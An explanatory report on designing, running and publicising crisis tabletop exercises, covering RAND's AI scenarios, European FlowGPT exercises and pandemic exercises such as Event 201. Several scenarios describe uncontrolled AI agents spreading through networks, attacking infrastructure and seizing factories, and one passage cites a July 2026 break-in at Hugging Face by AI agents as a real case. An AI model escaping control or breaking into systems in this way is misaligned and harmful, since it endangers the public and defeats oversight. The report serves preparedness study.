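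Some groups also consider what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or make it less severe. In RAND's 1993 nuclear exercises, this was a separate step called "the day before". It is the part of the method most directly relevant to preparedness, so organisers who are short of time should be reluctant to drop it.

A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts who watched then compare the notes from several runs and sort them into key issues (the judgements that decisions depended on), capabilities and playbooks. In the invented theft of an AI model, whether the thieves had made more copies would be a key issue, the means to trace a copy would be a capability, and a procedure for cutting off suspicious customers would be a playbook. Notetakers also record needs that players imply but don't state. This is sensible because people in a crisis don't list everything they need, but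 it means that some of the requests in an after-action report are an analyst's interpretation of the conversation.

If introductions, briefings and the look back take 40 minutes of a two-hour exercise, two turns get 40 minutes of discussion each, which gives ten players four minutes each per turn and 16 players two and a half. That is enough time for players to say what they fear and what they lack, but not to write a plan. CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office spent a full day on their exercise, considered a range of possible futures instead of a single crisis, and still called the findings preliminary. Testing an existing plan also takes longer, because officials have to open it and follow it. G7 finance ministers have agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks for this purpose, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. A Japanese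 official said the ministries would use the results to revise their manuals.

### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the cyberattack scenario, which it calls Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that an attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers, who have not been identified, have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents, which do not communicate and whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

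The players' first-turn recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted Beijing's help, which treating China as the attacker would have all but ruled out. An attack by terrorists would call for a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

The players therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps may be more useful to officials than the players' call for faster attribution, because a government can prepare them all without first establishing who is responsible.

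In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted citizens to help by destroying infected machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

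Smith and colleagues also published who took part, which few organisers do in such detail. The table adds up their categories.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had served in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. So the findings largely reflect what people who study such problems for a living think a government would need. RAND's own analysts then sorted the notes. RAND also did not choose the officials at random. It first invited people from offices that deal with AI, then widened the list to other security agencies and to policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject.

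The report usually states how many groups raised a point. In all four runs, participants said they needed to know who was responsible, feared further attacks, doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of machines, and wanted a back channel to Beijing. These points therefore also came up when only officials were in the room. Points that fewer groups raised may have come from analysts alone. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet links, and two worried about security and civil rights if companies had to build shutdown switches into many networked products.

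The script partly shaped even the unanimous points. In the published synopsis of the first turn, the government is already considering "shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents", so every group was likely to discuss shutdowns. The players' own additions are more informative. They thought companies, some of them foreign, would have to cooperate, and some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and the staff's options between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes the groups slightly harder to compare.

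As a better test, Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in later runs one thing earlier groups had asked for, such as a way to trace the attack quickly, and seeing whether it helps. If players who know the culprit on the first day still cannot agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle, and a government should probably spend its money on something other than tracing attacks.

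### Other scenarios, other demands

RAND's players also had to judge claims from companies and rival states without being able to check them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. American intelligence first learns that China will spend 200 billion dollars to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

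The players' advice followed from their assumptions. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting lead wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about a threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The time available also depended on what each player meant by AGI. Before the discussion, a facilitator could ask players to write down how likely they think the company's claim is to be true. The organisers could then tell whether players disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

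Players were more willing to escalate in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 about LING MAO, a fictional Chinese AI system that finds and repairs software faults. As it comes into use, American spies start losing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications firms, and Taiwan's systems fail just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that Beijing is responsible. Many players still argued for sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

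Doubt about the attacker led the Robot Insurgency players to look for steps that would be safe whoever was responsible, but it seems to have restrained the players facing LING MAO less. One likely reason is that LING MAO was clearly Chinese and was closing off American access regardless of who had launched the attacks, so the designers had in effect given the players a deadline. Players also risk nothing by recommending sabotage, which in a real crisis might start a war. The sessions are therefore weak evidence of how willing officials would be to escalate, but they do identify a situation in which the pressure to act early would be strong.

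*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published series on a single scenario in this group, with ten exercises and 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to decide whether AI only strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or act against the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress, and considered which acts should trigger retaliation.

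The players' most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in Munich could choose only among safeguards on AI tools, so they could not have ranked surveillance first. Surveillance would also catch natural outbreaks, so officials could support it without agreeing about AI. But the virus was already spreading when this exercise began, which made earlier warning an obvious request. A group that had to stop an attack still in preparation might have put intelligence first.

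RAND has used the same procedure for slower crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, and in nearly all of them players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. RAND reports that players in the games on Chinese influence campaigns struggled to work out quickly enough who was behind the unrest. Local officials might face the unrest first, without clear channels to federal agencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 more games with European players or settings.

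Adding these totals together would probably count some games twice, because the economic report and RAND's synthesis on loss of control both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, played over overlapping months. Findings that recur across the reports are also less independent than they look, since one centre wrote the scenarios and sorted the notes.

### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

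Three exercises in Europe involved participants closer to those who would make the decisions in a real crisis. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each country. The total of 45 to 60 was roughly three times the number in the four Robot Insurgency runs. The organisers wanted to help officials engage practically with AI risks, and based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence.

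The officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer is a national champion, a company that the government has publicly backed and funded. Ministers can ask the company to block suspicious users, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, and they can threaten its funding. They have reason to hesitate, because acting against the company means admitting their own failure and damaging a business they had presented as a strategic asset. Two Moonshots ends with a company asking for government support, and FlowGPT shows one way that support could go wrong.

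The second turn introduces an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints. The rival is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run a copy. Even if the makers of FlowGPT did everything ministers asked, criminals could switch to the rival. Criminals running their own copies would have no account to close, and withdrawing the model would not remove existing copies. A government could no longer rely on restricting the tool and would have to protect the likely victims.

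The organisers used the second turn well by removing the assumption behind the obvious plan, which let the officials see which of their ideas still worked. Many scenarios only add more damage, which makes players more anxious without challenging their earlier plan.

Shamir and colleagues refer to six main issues in their summary but list seven. One was deciding when a growing number of AI-assisted attacks becomes a national crisis rather than routine police and security work. Others were how to deal with the national champion and how to manage risks when the only assessment came from the developer, which might be biased. The rival model raised the problem of preventing misuse that nobody could easily monitor. To protect critical infrastructure, officials proposed measures ranging from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on their own systems. They also discussed using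 the attention and money that a crisis brings to build lasting institutions.

Officials also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat with only a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Wide sharing lets more countries close the same gap, but it also reveals to hostile governments what the sender knows and how it found out.

The table lists the officials' six priorities for preparation. The last column is a judgement about how well each would work against the open-weight model and does not come from the exercises.

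| Priority | What happened without it | Use against the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis | Officials debated what they were facing instead of responding | Unchanged |
| Regular reviews of cyberdefences | Agencies did not know how exposed they were and could not decide what to protect first | Greater, because defence matters more |
| Independent technical capacity to assess AI | The government had to rely on the developer's account | Greater, because officials could test the published model without permission |
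| Targeted crisis communications | Officials thought broad warnings or silence less useful than practical advice to the most exposed | Unchanged |
| International frameworks that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow | Greater, if the developer is abroad |
| Regular information from developers | The government knew only what the developer chose to share | Small, unless the new developer also depends on public money |

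Five of the six would still work if leverage were lost. A ministry that can afford only some of them should therefore be wary of starting with an arrangement that depends on one cooperative company, although it may be the cheapest.

The exercises are weaker evidence about open-weight models themselves. The organisers decided that the rival would equal FlowGPT and have little protection, so officials were bound to find it alarming. The request for independent technical capacity also resembles work the UK AI Security Institute already does. But RAND's players wanted much the same thing in other scenarios, including Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots. In all these scenarios, players lacked trustworthy information about an AI system, which made them likely to ask for it. Real governments often depend on developers for such information too, so the difficulty was realistic.

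### What goes wrong in the room

Some exercises fail because nobody decided beforehand what they were for. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes security researcher Brian Donohue, who says groups without a clear purpose end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard, who runs exercises for the consulting firm Booz Allen, wants separate objectives for technical teams and executives. The technical team might practise its documented procedures and note where it improvises, while executives decide whether to pay a ransom. In a two-hour exercise for ministers, one decision per turn is probably enough.

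Officials in an AI exercise may most often waste time arguing over what kind of crisis it is. In the FlowGPT exercises, officials without an agreed threshold spent part of their time on this argument. The Center for Strategic and International Studies developed three games about a deadly cyberattack on the United States to see whether deaths would push policymakers towards stronger, even military, responses (Harding 2025, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*). American governments had treated most earlier cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes, and the games showed how much confusion a deadly one would probably cause.

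A facilitator can tell that players are stuck on what counts as a crisis when half the turn has gone and nobody has proposed an action. She shouldn't cut the argument off immediately, because it may be the exercise's most important finding. If the health minister wants to declare a crisis when hospitals turn patients away and the interior minister wants to wait for proof that a hostile state is responsible, the notetaker should record both positions. Then the facilitator can announce that the prime minister has declared an emergency and ask what each department will do. She can return to the threshold in the debrief, when players have seen the harm caused by the delay. They may do better to define the threshold by damage, such as the number of hospitals affected, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether AI was involved.

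Players may also refuse to accept the premise. This shows when a player stops asking the briefing expert about the crisis and starts asking the organisers about the scenario. Doubts about the scenario need different treatment from doubts a player can raise in her role. In Two Moonshots, the claim about AGI comes from a company with an interest in making it, so a player who thinks AGI is decades away can stay in her role and advise the president not to believe it. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the government has confirmed that AI agents are responsible, so a player who finds this impossible has to step out of her role to object.

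Scenario writers can avoid much of the argument over a doubtful claim by having a character make it. If the claim has to be true for the story to work, the facilitator can point to the scenario's notes on what is demonstrated and what is invented. The facilitator can also answer part of the doubt about rogue agents with a real case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If a player is still unconvinced, it helps to ask what evidence would change her mind, write down her answer and ask her to play the next half hour as if she had that evidence. The organisers learn from her answer what a sceptical ministry would want to see in a real crisis, which they would not learn by pressing her to agree.

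Steering is harder to notice because the facilitator's role gives her good reasons to do it. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor sets the agenda, calls on speakers and sums up for the president. In RAND's format, the players also discuss options that are presented as their staff's work but prepared by the organisers. If a group only picks from this list, the players may think it is complete, or they may be too rushed or polite to say that it isn't. A summary containing proposals that no player made is a clearer sign of steering.

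An organiser with several groups can ask half of them for their own ideas before showing them the list of options. If those groups propose different measures, the list partly influenced the other groups' choices. She can also check the list for gaps against the guiding questions for officials in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), which deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks and cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies. A list with four military options and nothing about banks will probably steer the players, even if the facilitator is neutral. At the end of each turn, one player should state the recommendation and the others should confirm it.

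An AI expert can take over the discussion without meaning to. Ministers may start looking to the expert before they answer, and the group may end up arguing about how a model works instead of deciding whether to warn hospitals. Analysts outnumbered officials in the first three Robot Insurgency runs, but Smith and colleagues do not report who spoke most, so it is unclear whether this happened. Organisers could easily record speaking time by role.

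In RAND's procedure, a briefing expert answers technical questions and the players make the decisions. This partly prevents experts from silencing the other participants, but only if the other experts in the room don't answer as well. The facilitator can also call on the officials first or take someone out of play. Hurley mentions an inject from exercises for energy companies in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. If the group can't continue without its AI expert, it has found a gap in its preparedness. A senior minister can silence a room just as effectively, and the facilitator can use the same inject to take the minister out of play.

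### What the players wanted to know

The questions that players ask in a crisis exercise don't necessarily require them to know how to carry out the attack, which should partly reassure organisers who worry about information hazards. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues from Robot Insurgency, and none required this knowledge. Four concern the government's own options and their effects: which machines it could shut down, which infrastructure it should disconnect first, what emergency measures would do to the economy, and how the public would react. The other three concern the attacker's identity, the chance of more attacks and the intentions of the AI agents.

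Similarly, officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted to know how dangerous the model was and how exposed their own systems were. The Cyber Surprise players wanted to know how capable LING MAO was and, more surprisingly, how far comparable American models had come. At Chatham House, a London think tank, former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar played the British prime minister in a simulated AI and cyber disaster. According to Head Topics' *Leo Varadkar Simulates UK PM Role in Chatham House Cyber Attack Exercise*, the players worked on what to tell the public and which questions to ask experts.

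Nearly all the recorded questions concern consequences, the kind of capability, or the points where a government could intervene. But the list of vulnerable infrastructure is the clearest hazard among them, and an organiser who guards only the method of attack would leave it unprotected.

This evidence is biased. RAND's notetakers look for issues, capabilities and playbooks, and a question about how the agents got into a power station doesn't fit these categories well. If an official asked one, the briefing expert may have answered it in a sentence, or the researchers may have left it out of a public report. Organisers could find out whether officials ask such questions by recording every question word for word, along with the decision that depended on it. They could restrict access to the full record. If a minister asks about the method and no decision follows from the answer, the next scenario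 can leave the method out.

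## Reporting the exercise to officials and the public

An exercise leaves its organisers with notes, perhaps a recording, and sometimes a list of weaknesses that an attacker could use. They can brief a few officials in private, publish an after-action report, release an edited video, give journalists access or broadcast the exercise live. They have to decide on press access and broadcasting before the exercise starts, because players speak differently when strangers are listening.

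### Who hears about the exercise

| Form | Whom it reaches | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Ministers and staff who can act | Outsiders cannot check the assumptions, and a leak makes the exercise look secretive |
| After-action report | Ministry staff, researchers, journalists | It may come out months later, expose weaknesses or shrink to a headline |
| Edited video | Busy officials, legislators, the public | Editing keeps the drama and drops the caveats, and people share clips without their labels |
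| Press access | People who would never open a report | Journalists choose the emphasis, and players guard their words |
| Live broadcast | Anyone | Players perform for the audience, and nobody can take back a sensitive remark |

A ministry testing its own plan should usually keep the discussion private and publish only a summary. If the interior minister discovers that nobody has the authority to order a data centre shut, her staff need time to fix that before attackers hear of it. But publication lets specialists dispute the exercise's assumptions, as they disputed the transmission rate in Dark Winter. Officials who hear only from the organisers may never learn of such objections.

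Organisers who want to raise the alarm have more reason to go public, since legislators and voters can press a government that ignores a private briefing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which counts Dark Winter among its past exercises, broadcast pandemic exercises in 2018 and 2019. The second, Event 201, became famous after conspiracy theorists claimed it showed that the COVID-19 pandemic had been planned.

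### Clade X

The first exercise took place in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, nearly 150 invited guests watched in the room and anyone could watch on Facebook. Ten players, most of them former senior officials, acted out a series of meetings called by the National Security Council. Susan Brooks, a serving member of the House of Representatives, played a member of Congress. Tara O'Toole, who had helped design Dark Winter, played the secretary of homeland security.

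Clade X was a fictional parainfluenza virus, moderately contagious and moderately lethal, with no effective drug or vaccine. In the scenario, which spanned several months and ended in catastrophe, the players had to advise the president on ten policy questions, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's executive summary. They got their information from news clips, staff briefings and updates from the agencies they represented.

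The Center published its policy recommendations the same day, in *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). The first of its six goals was to be able to make new vaccines and drugs within months instead of years. *Implications of Clade X for National Policy*, which explains the goals, is labelled "background material" for the exercise, so the organisers had probably settled on their advice before the exercise began. Publishing the same day let guests and journalists read the recommendations while they were still paying attention. But readers could have mistaken the six goals for lessons from the discussion, and the Center could have prevented this by printing the players' own conclusions separately.

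CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes a later version of the scenario that Thomas Inglesby, the Center's director, led for members of Congress, including Brooks and Ami Bera. An organiser who has already paid for a scenario and its news clips can rerun it fairly cheaply, and doing so lets sitting legislators make the decisions themselves when they might otherwise only have watched a recording.

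### Event 201

The second broadcast exercise, Event 201, took place at the Pierre hotel in New York on 18 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists the Center, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation as hosts. Open Philanthropy funded the exercise, as it had Clade X. The name came from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemics a year, one of which would eventually grow into a severe pandemic.

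The hosts wanted to show where governments would need private companies in such a crisis, so they recruited fifteen players from government and business. The companies included Marriott, Lufthansa, the public relations firm Edelman, the medical supplier Henry Schein and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson. The other players included Avril Haines, a former deputy national security advisor; Stephen Redd, a deputy director of the CDC; George Gao, the head of the CDC's Chinese counterpart; an official of Singapore's central bank; and the Gates Foundation's own head of global development.

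Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* calls them a "Pandemic Emergency Board". For three and a half hours they watched recorded news broadcasts, heard briefings and discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication with the public. Nearly 130 guests and some journalists were in the room, and the discussion was broadcast live. The Center later posted about three hours of video and a twelve-minute version.

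The fictional disease, CAPS, came from a new coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to people. The designers modelled it largely on SARS, which had spread in 2003, but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. It began on pig farms in Brazil, moved through hospitals and then spread rapidly in the crowded, poor districts of South American cities. Air travellers took it to Portugal, the United States and China. In the first months, total cases doubled every week. One antiviral drug helped the sick but did little to slow the spread, and the designers ruled out a vaccine in the first year. When the story stopped after 18 months, 65 million people had died, and the pandemic was slowing only because fewer people were left to infect.

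The three hosts then made seven recommendations:

1. Governments, companies and international organisations should agree in advance how to use corporate resources such as logistics and social media in a pandemic.
2. They should enlarge the international stockpiles of vaccines and medicines.
3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
4. Governments should pay for the capacity to develop and make vaccines, drugs and tests quickly.
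5. Businesses should lobby for better preparation.
6. International organisations should plan to limit the economic damage.
7. Governments and media companies should find better ways to counter false information.

Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, told Contagion that such exercises were "primarily educational tools" (*Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*). He wanted policymakers and business leaders to see that a pandemic could disrupt a country as badly as a national security crisis.

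### Recommendations that came after the outbreak

The hosts released their recommendations on 17 January 2020, 13 weeks after the exercise (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). The World Health Organization (WHO) had heard of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan more than two weeks earlier, so no government could have read the published advice before the outbreak. Governments then had eight weeks before the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, which was too little time to negotiate agreements with shipping companies or build a vaccine stockpile.

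The players could have passed on the advice faster. Gao and Redd heard the whole discussion in October, and Gao's agency was among the first to deal with the real virus. Staff at any ministry could also have watched the video. But the Center names no government that by the end of December had changed a plan or a budget because of the exercise, and ten weeks is very little time to do either.

There is little sign that the exercise influenced what governments did in 2020. The hosts had urged governments to keep borders open, but most countries closed theirs. The governments may have been right, since the hosts had written that recommendation with trade in mind and an airline among the participants. A government that doesn't follow an exercise's recommendations hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

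Footnotes to the recommendations show that their authors were still consulting sources on 5 December, so they were probably polishing the text for publication. Organisers who need three months for that can still send the relevant ministries a two-page private version within a week, with the players' main points and a warning that the analysis is not finished.

### How the claims spread

In the week after the recommendations came out, articles linked them with the news from China. Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) mentioned Event 201 to explain why the Center's researchers were not entirely surprised by the virus. Medical Xpress (2020) described a simulated coronavirus outbreak "that resulted in near global collapse", which is stronger than the wording in the Center's own summary, "increasingly severe economic and social consequences". Neither article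 made any accusations, but readers could now connect the October exercise and its 65 million simulated deaths with a real coronavirus that appeared in December.

People soon began asking the Center whether it had predicted the outbreak. Others claimed that the hosts, above all Bill Gates, had planned it. The Center replied on 24 January 2020, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*, that the exercise was not a prediction, that the organisers had said so at the time, and that they were not now predicting 65 million deaths.

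That much was clear and prompt, but the Center then added that the inputs for its fictional virus "are not similar to nCoV-2019", as the new virus was then called. This was a risky claim, because scientists had known about the disease for less than a month. The real virus turned out to spread through people with mild symptoms, as the fictional one did, and a suspicious reader who noticed this could conclude that the Center had something to hide. The organisers would have been safer explaining that they chose a coronavirus because SARS had already shown what one could do, and pointing to the description of their model.

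The best evidence on what happened to the claims comes from *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets*, a study by Gerts, Shelley and colleagues (2020) at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They collected about 120 million tweets on COVID-19 from 21 January to 8 May 2020 and studied the English ones. Using keywords, they picked out 1.8 million tweets related to four conspiracy theories, one of which held that Gates or his foundation had created or profited from the virus. Two people labelled a sample, and a model trained on that sample classified the rest. A second model tracked which words became more or less prominent from week to week.

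In the first weeks, tweets about the Gates theory relied heavily on the terms "predicted", "simulation", "event" and "kill_65m", which the researchers trace to Event 201. By April, the names of Anthony Fauci, the US government's infectious disease expert, and of a doctor who claimed that Fauci and Gates were exploiting the pandemic had replaced these terms. Claims about who had patented the virus also turned into claims about vaccines and microchips. The theory's followers seem to have used material from the exercise early on and later replaced it.

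The tweet counts don't show how many people believed these claims. The researchers counted a tweet as misinformation even if it refuted the theory, so a tweet defending the Center would have added to the total. In a check against hand-labelled tweets, only 56 per cent of those the classifier assigned to the Gates theory belonged there. Twitter users are also not typical of the population.

*COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists several possible roots of the Gates theory, including the 2019 pandemic simulations, a 2015 talk in which Gates warned of an epidemic, and a patent application with three sixes in its number. The theory might well have flourished without Event 201, but having a famous billionaire as co-host made it easier to blame a person for a scenario that a committee of specialists had written.

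The claims may have done some harm. *Pandemic or "Plandemic"?* reviews studies in which some people who believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories followed public health rules less closely than they should have. Those studies concern belief in conspiracies generally, so they do not show how much of the harm, if any, came from claims about an exercise.

### The monkeypox exercise of 2021

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative held its third yearly exercise with the Munich Security Conference, this time online. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac report in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (2021) that 19 leaders and experts took part, including the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, a serving director on the US National Security Council and, again, Gao.

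The outbreak began in Brinia, an invented country of 250 million people, with 1,421 cases of monkeypox and four deaths. Sequencing showed that existing vaccines would not work against this strain. By the second turn the virus had reached 83 countries, and an invented republic called Dranma was doing better than other countries because it had acted early. In the third turn the players learned that terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory and engineered the virus. The scenario ended with 3.2 billion cases and 271 million deaths.

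NTI had chosen monkeypox partly because it was unlike COVID-19 and would raise different questions. The scenario used fictional countries but exact dates, and a one-page timeline in the report has the word "attack" next to 15 May 2022.

That same month, health authorities began finding monkeypox in countries where it does not normally spread. People shared the report on social media, and some claimed that NTI had known about the outbreak in advance or arranged it. NTI responded with a statement and a Q&A, and put a notice at the top of the report's web page, where anyone arriving from a hostile post would see it.

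This reply was better than the Center's. NTI admitted at once that its fictional start date roughly matched the real one. It explained who had proposed monkeypox and why, and showed that the danger was already public knowledge, since Nigeria had been reporting cases since 2017. On the current outbreak, it mainly repeated what public health experts were saying and marked its own opinions as such. But NTI called the match "purely a coincidence" without explaining why the scenario needed a calendar date at all. The players needed to know only how much time had passed, and labels such as "day 0", "day 21" and "month 8" would have shown that without giving a date that could match a real outbreak's.

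NTI continued to set its scenarios on specific future dates. The first turn of its 2025 exercise on AI and biology was set on 15 July 2026. If an unusual outbreak had been in the news that week, NTI would have faced the same questions again.

### What a resemblance proves

Conspiracy theorists take the resemblance between the outbreak in Event 201 and COVID-19 as proof of guilt. Admirers of these exercises can also overrate the resemblance, by taking it as proof of foresight. Diplomatic Courier, for example, called the outbreak in the exercise "eerily similar" to COVID-19, as though that were to the exercise's credit.

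The designers picked a relative of SARS because scientists already feared such viruses. Anyone who writes many scenarios about well-known dangers will eventually write one that resembles a later event, and people remember the matches. Few people discuss the timing of Dark Winter or Clade X, because no smallpox attack or engineered parainfluenza virus followed.

The exercises also resemble the real outbreaks less closely than they first seem to. Event 201's scenario had 65 million deaths in 18 months, while COVID-19 had caused about five million known deaths by November 2021, nearly two years in. The first people outside trials received a vaccine within about a year of the first cases, which Event 201's designers had ruled out. In the monkeypox exercise, about 8.5 per cent of patients died, whereas NTI put the historical rate for the strain that was actually spreading at up to 1 per cent.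 Vaccines failed in the exercise, but in 2022 an existing smallpox vaccine gave protection. A government that had prepared for the exercise's version would have hurried to develop a new vaccine, when it actually needed to distribute one it could already buy.

The Event 201 players discussed shortages of medical supplies, market panic and false information, all of which became serious problems within six months. This suggests that the designers understood how a pandemic strains governments, whatever virus causes it. But an exercise improves a response only if somebody acts differently because of it, for instance by signing a contract for masks in November instead of March. There is no public evidence that Event 201 led to such a decision. A scenario that never comes true could easily do more good if it led a ministry to repair a weakness that a different crisis would later have exposed.

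### Reporting an AI exercise

Organisers of AI exercises should expect a real event to resemble one of their scenarios by coincidence. Suppose an organiser has nine scenarios, as RAND did after about a year, and each has, say, an independent one in ten chance of resembling a real event within two years. The chance of at least one match is then 61 per cent. AI also changes faster than virology, and many people already distrust the companies developing it.

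Every published item, including each separate video clip, should carry the fiction label. The Center now puts the same notice at the top of its pages on Clade X, Event 201 and *Catastrophic Contagion*, an exercise it held in 2022 with the WHO and the Gates Foundation. According to the notice, both the scenario and "the inputs experts used for modeling the potential impact" were fictional. Labeling the scenario as fictional is useful, but calling all the inputs fictional goes too far. The designers of Event 201 based their virus largely on a real one, and an official told that all the inputs are made up has little reason to take the results seriously. Organizers should publish the assumptions with the report and mark each as demonstrated, extrapolated or invented. A dated list of sources also shows that the danger was public knowledge before the exercise.

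Humour also needs care. Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?*, an account from inside Event 201, includes the remark that CAPS "isn't a real virus (yet)". This was a harmless joke about preparedness, but after January 2020 readers could take it as a hint of foreknowledge.

Exact dates and real actors belong in a scenario only if a decision depends on them. Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency in "late 2025–early 2026", which is safer than an exact date, but RAND published the report on 22 October 2025, when that period was just beginning. The scenario also names Los Angeles. If hackers had crippled the city's water supply that winter, screenshots of the report would have spread as NTI's timeline did. An unnamed large city would have worked equally well for the players. China is harder to remove, because the players' choices depended on it.

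Before the report comes out, the organisers should prepare a reply and authorise someone to release it, even at a weekend. The reply should say when they wrote the scenario, why they chose this threat and how the exercise differed from the event in the news. It should refer people to investigators for any facts they are still establishing. Gerts and colleagues warn that correcting a narrow conspiracy theory can introduce it to people who had never heard of it. The organisers should therefore post the reply on the report's page and send it to anyone who asks, but publicise it more widely only once the claim is common.

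Secrecy does not solve the problem. If papers from one of the AI companies' private catastrophe exercises leaked after a real catastrophe, the public would have only the company's word that it had been planning a response. The Center could at least point to a full recording that anyone had been free to watch. A company that cannot publish its scenario could still announce beforehand that it holds such exercises, who takes part and why.

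Press coverage can distort a report even when no conspiracy theory is involved, as when Euronews left some players' doubts out of its article on the Munich exercise. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency would be easy to distort in the same way. A hypothetical headline might read "Stopping rogue AI nearly impossible, US officials find". Smith and colleagues write that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the players thought so because of how far the AI agents had already spread, which the researchers had decided when they wrote the scenario. Most of the players were not officials, and nobody had tested a response. Because of the exercise's name, a journalist in a hurry may also write about robots and leave out the water and power systems.

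Organisers can write the two sentences that journalists are most likely to copy, though they can't choose the headline. For Robot Insurgency, the sentences might be: "Fifty people, a third of them current or former officials, discussed a fictional attack by AI agents that had already spread around the world. Many participants thought the United States had no adequate plan for such an attack."

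## Turning exercise findings into plans and resources

Even after a good exercise and an honest report, a government may be no better prepared until someone changes a law, a budget or a plan. Britain and the United States both ran large pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19, and official documents show which lessons they had acted on by the time the virus arrived.

### Five steps from a finding to preparedness

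In an exercise about the fictional theft of an AI model, ministers found that none of them knew who could order companies to cut off suspicious customers. The table shows how that finding moves through five steps.

| Step | After the invented theft | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A senior lawyer in the justice ministry | The task belongs to "the government", or the owner changes jobs |
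| Deadline | A draft law within three months | The date slips and no minister asks why |
| Money or legal authority | Parliament creates the power and pays for staff to use it at any hour | The owner has neither and can only write memos |
| Written plan | A playbook with the form, the person who signs it and a deputy | Only one ministry has a copy, or the plan fits only the last crisis |
| Repeat test | Different officials play the same turn a year later | Nobody repeats it, or the new scenario avoids the weakness |

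An official who is responsible for a problem but has no deadline will deal with more urgent work first. If she has a deadline but no money, she will probably write a document rather than fix the problem. A new legal power is of little use in an overnight emergency if nobody has written down whom to call.

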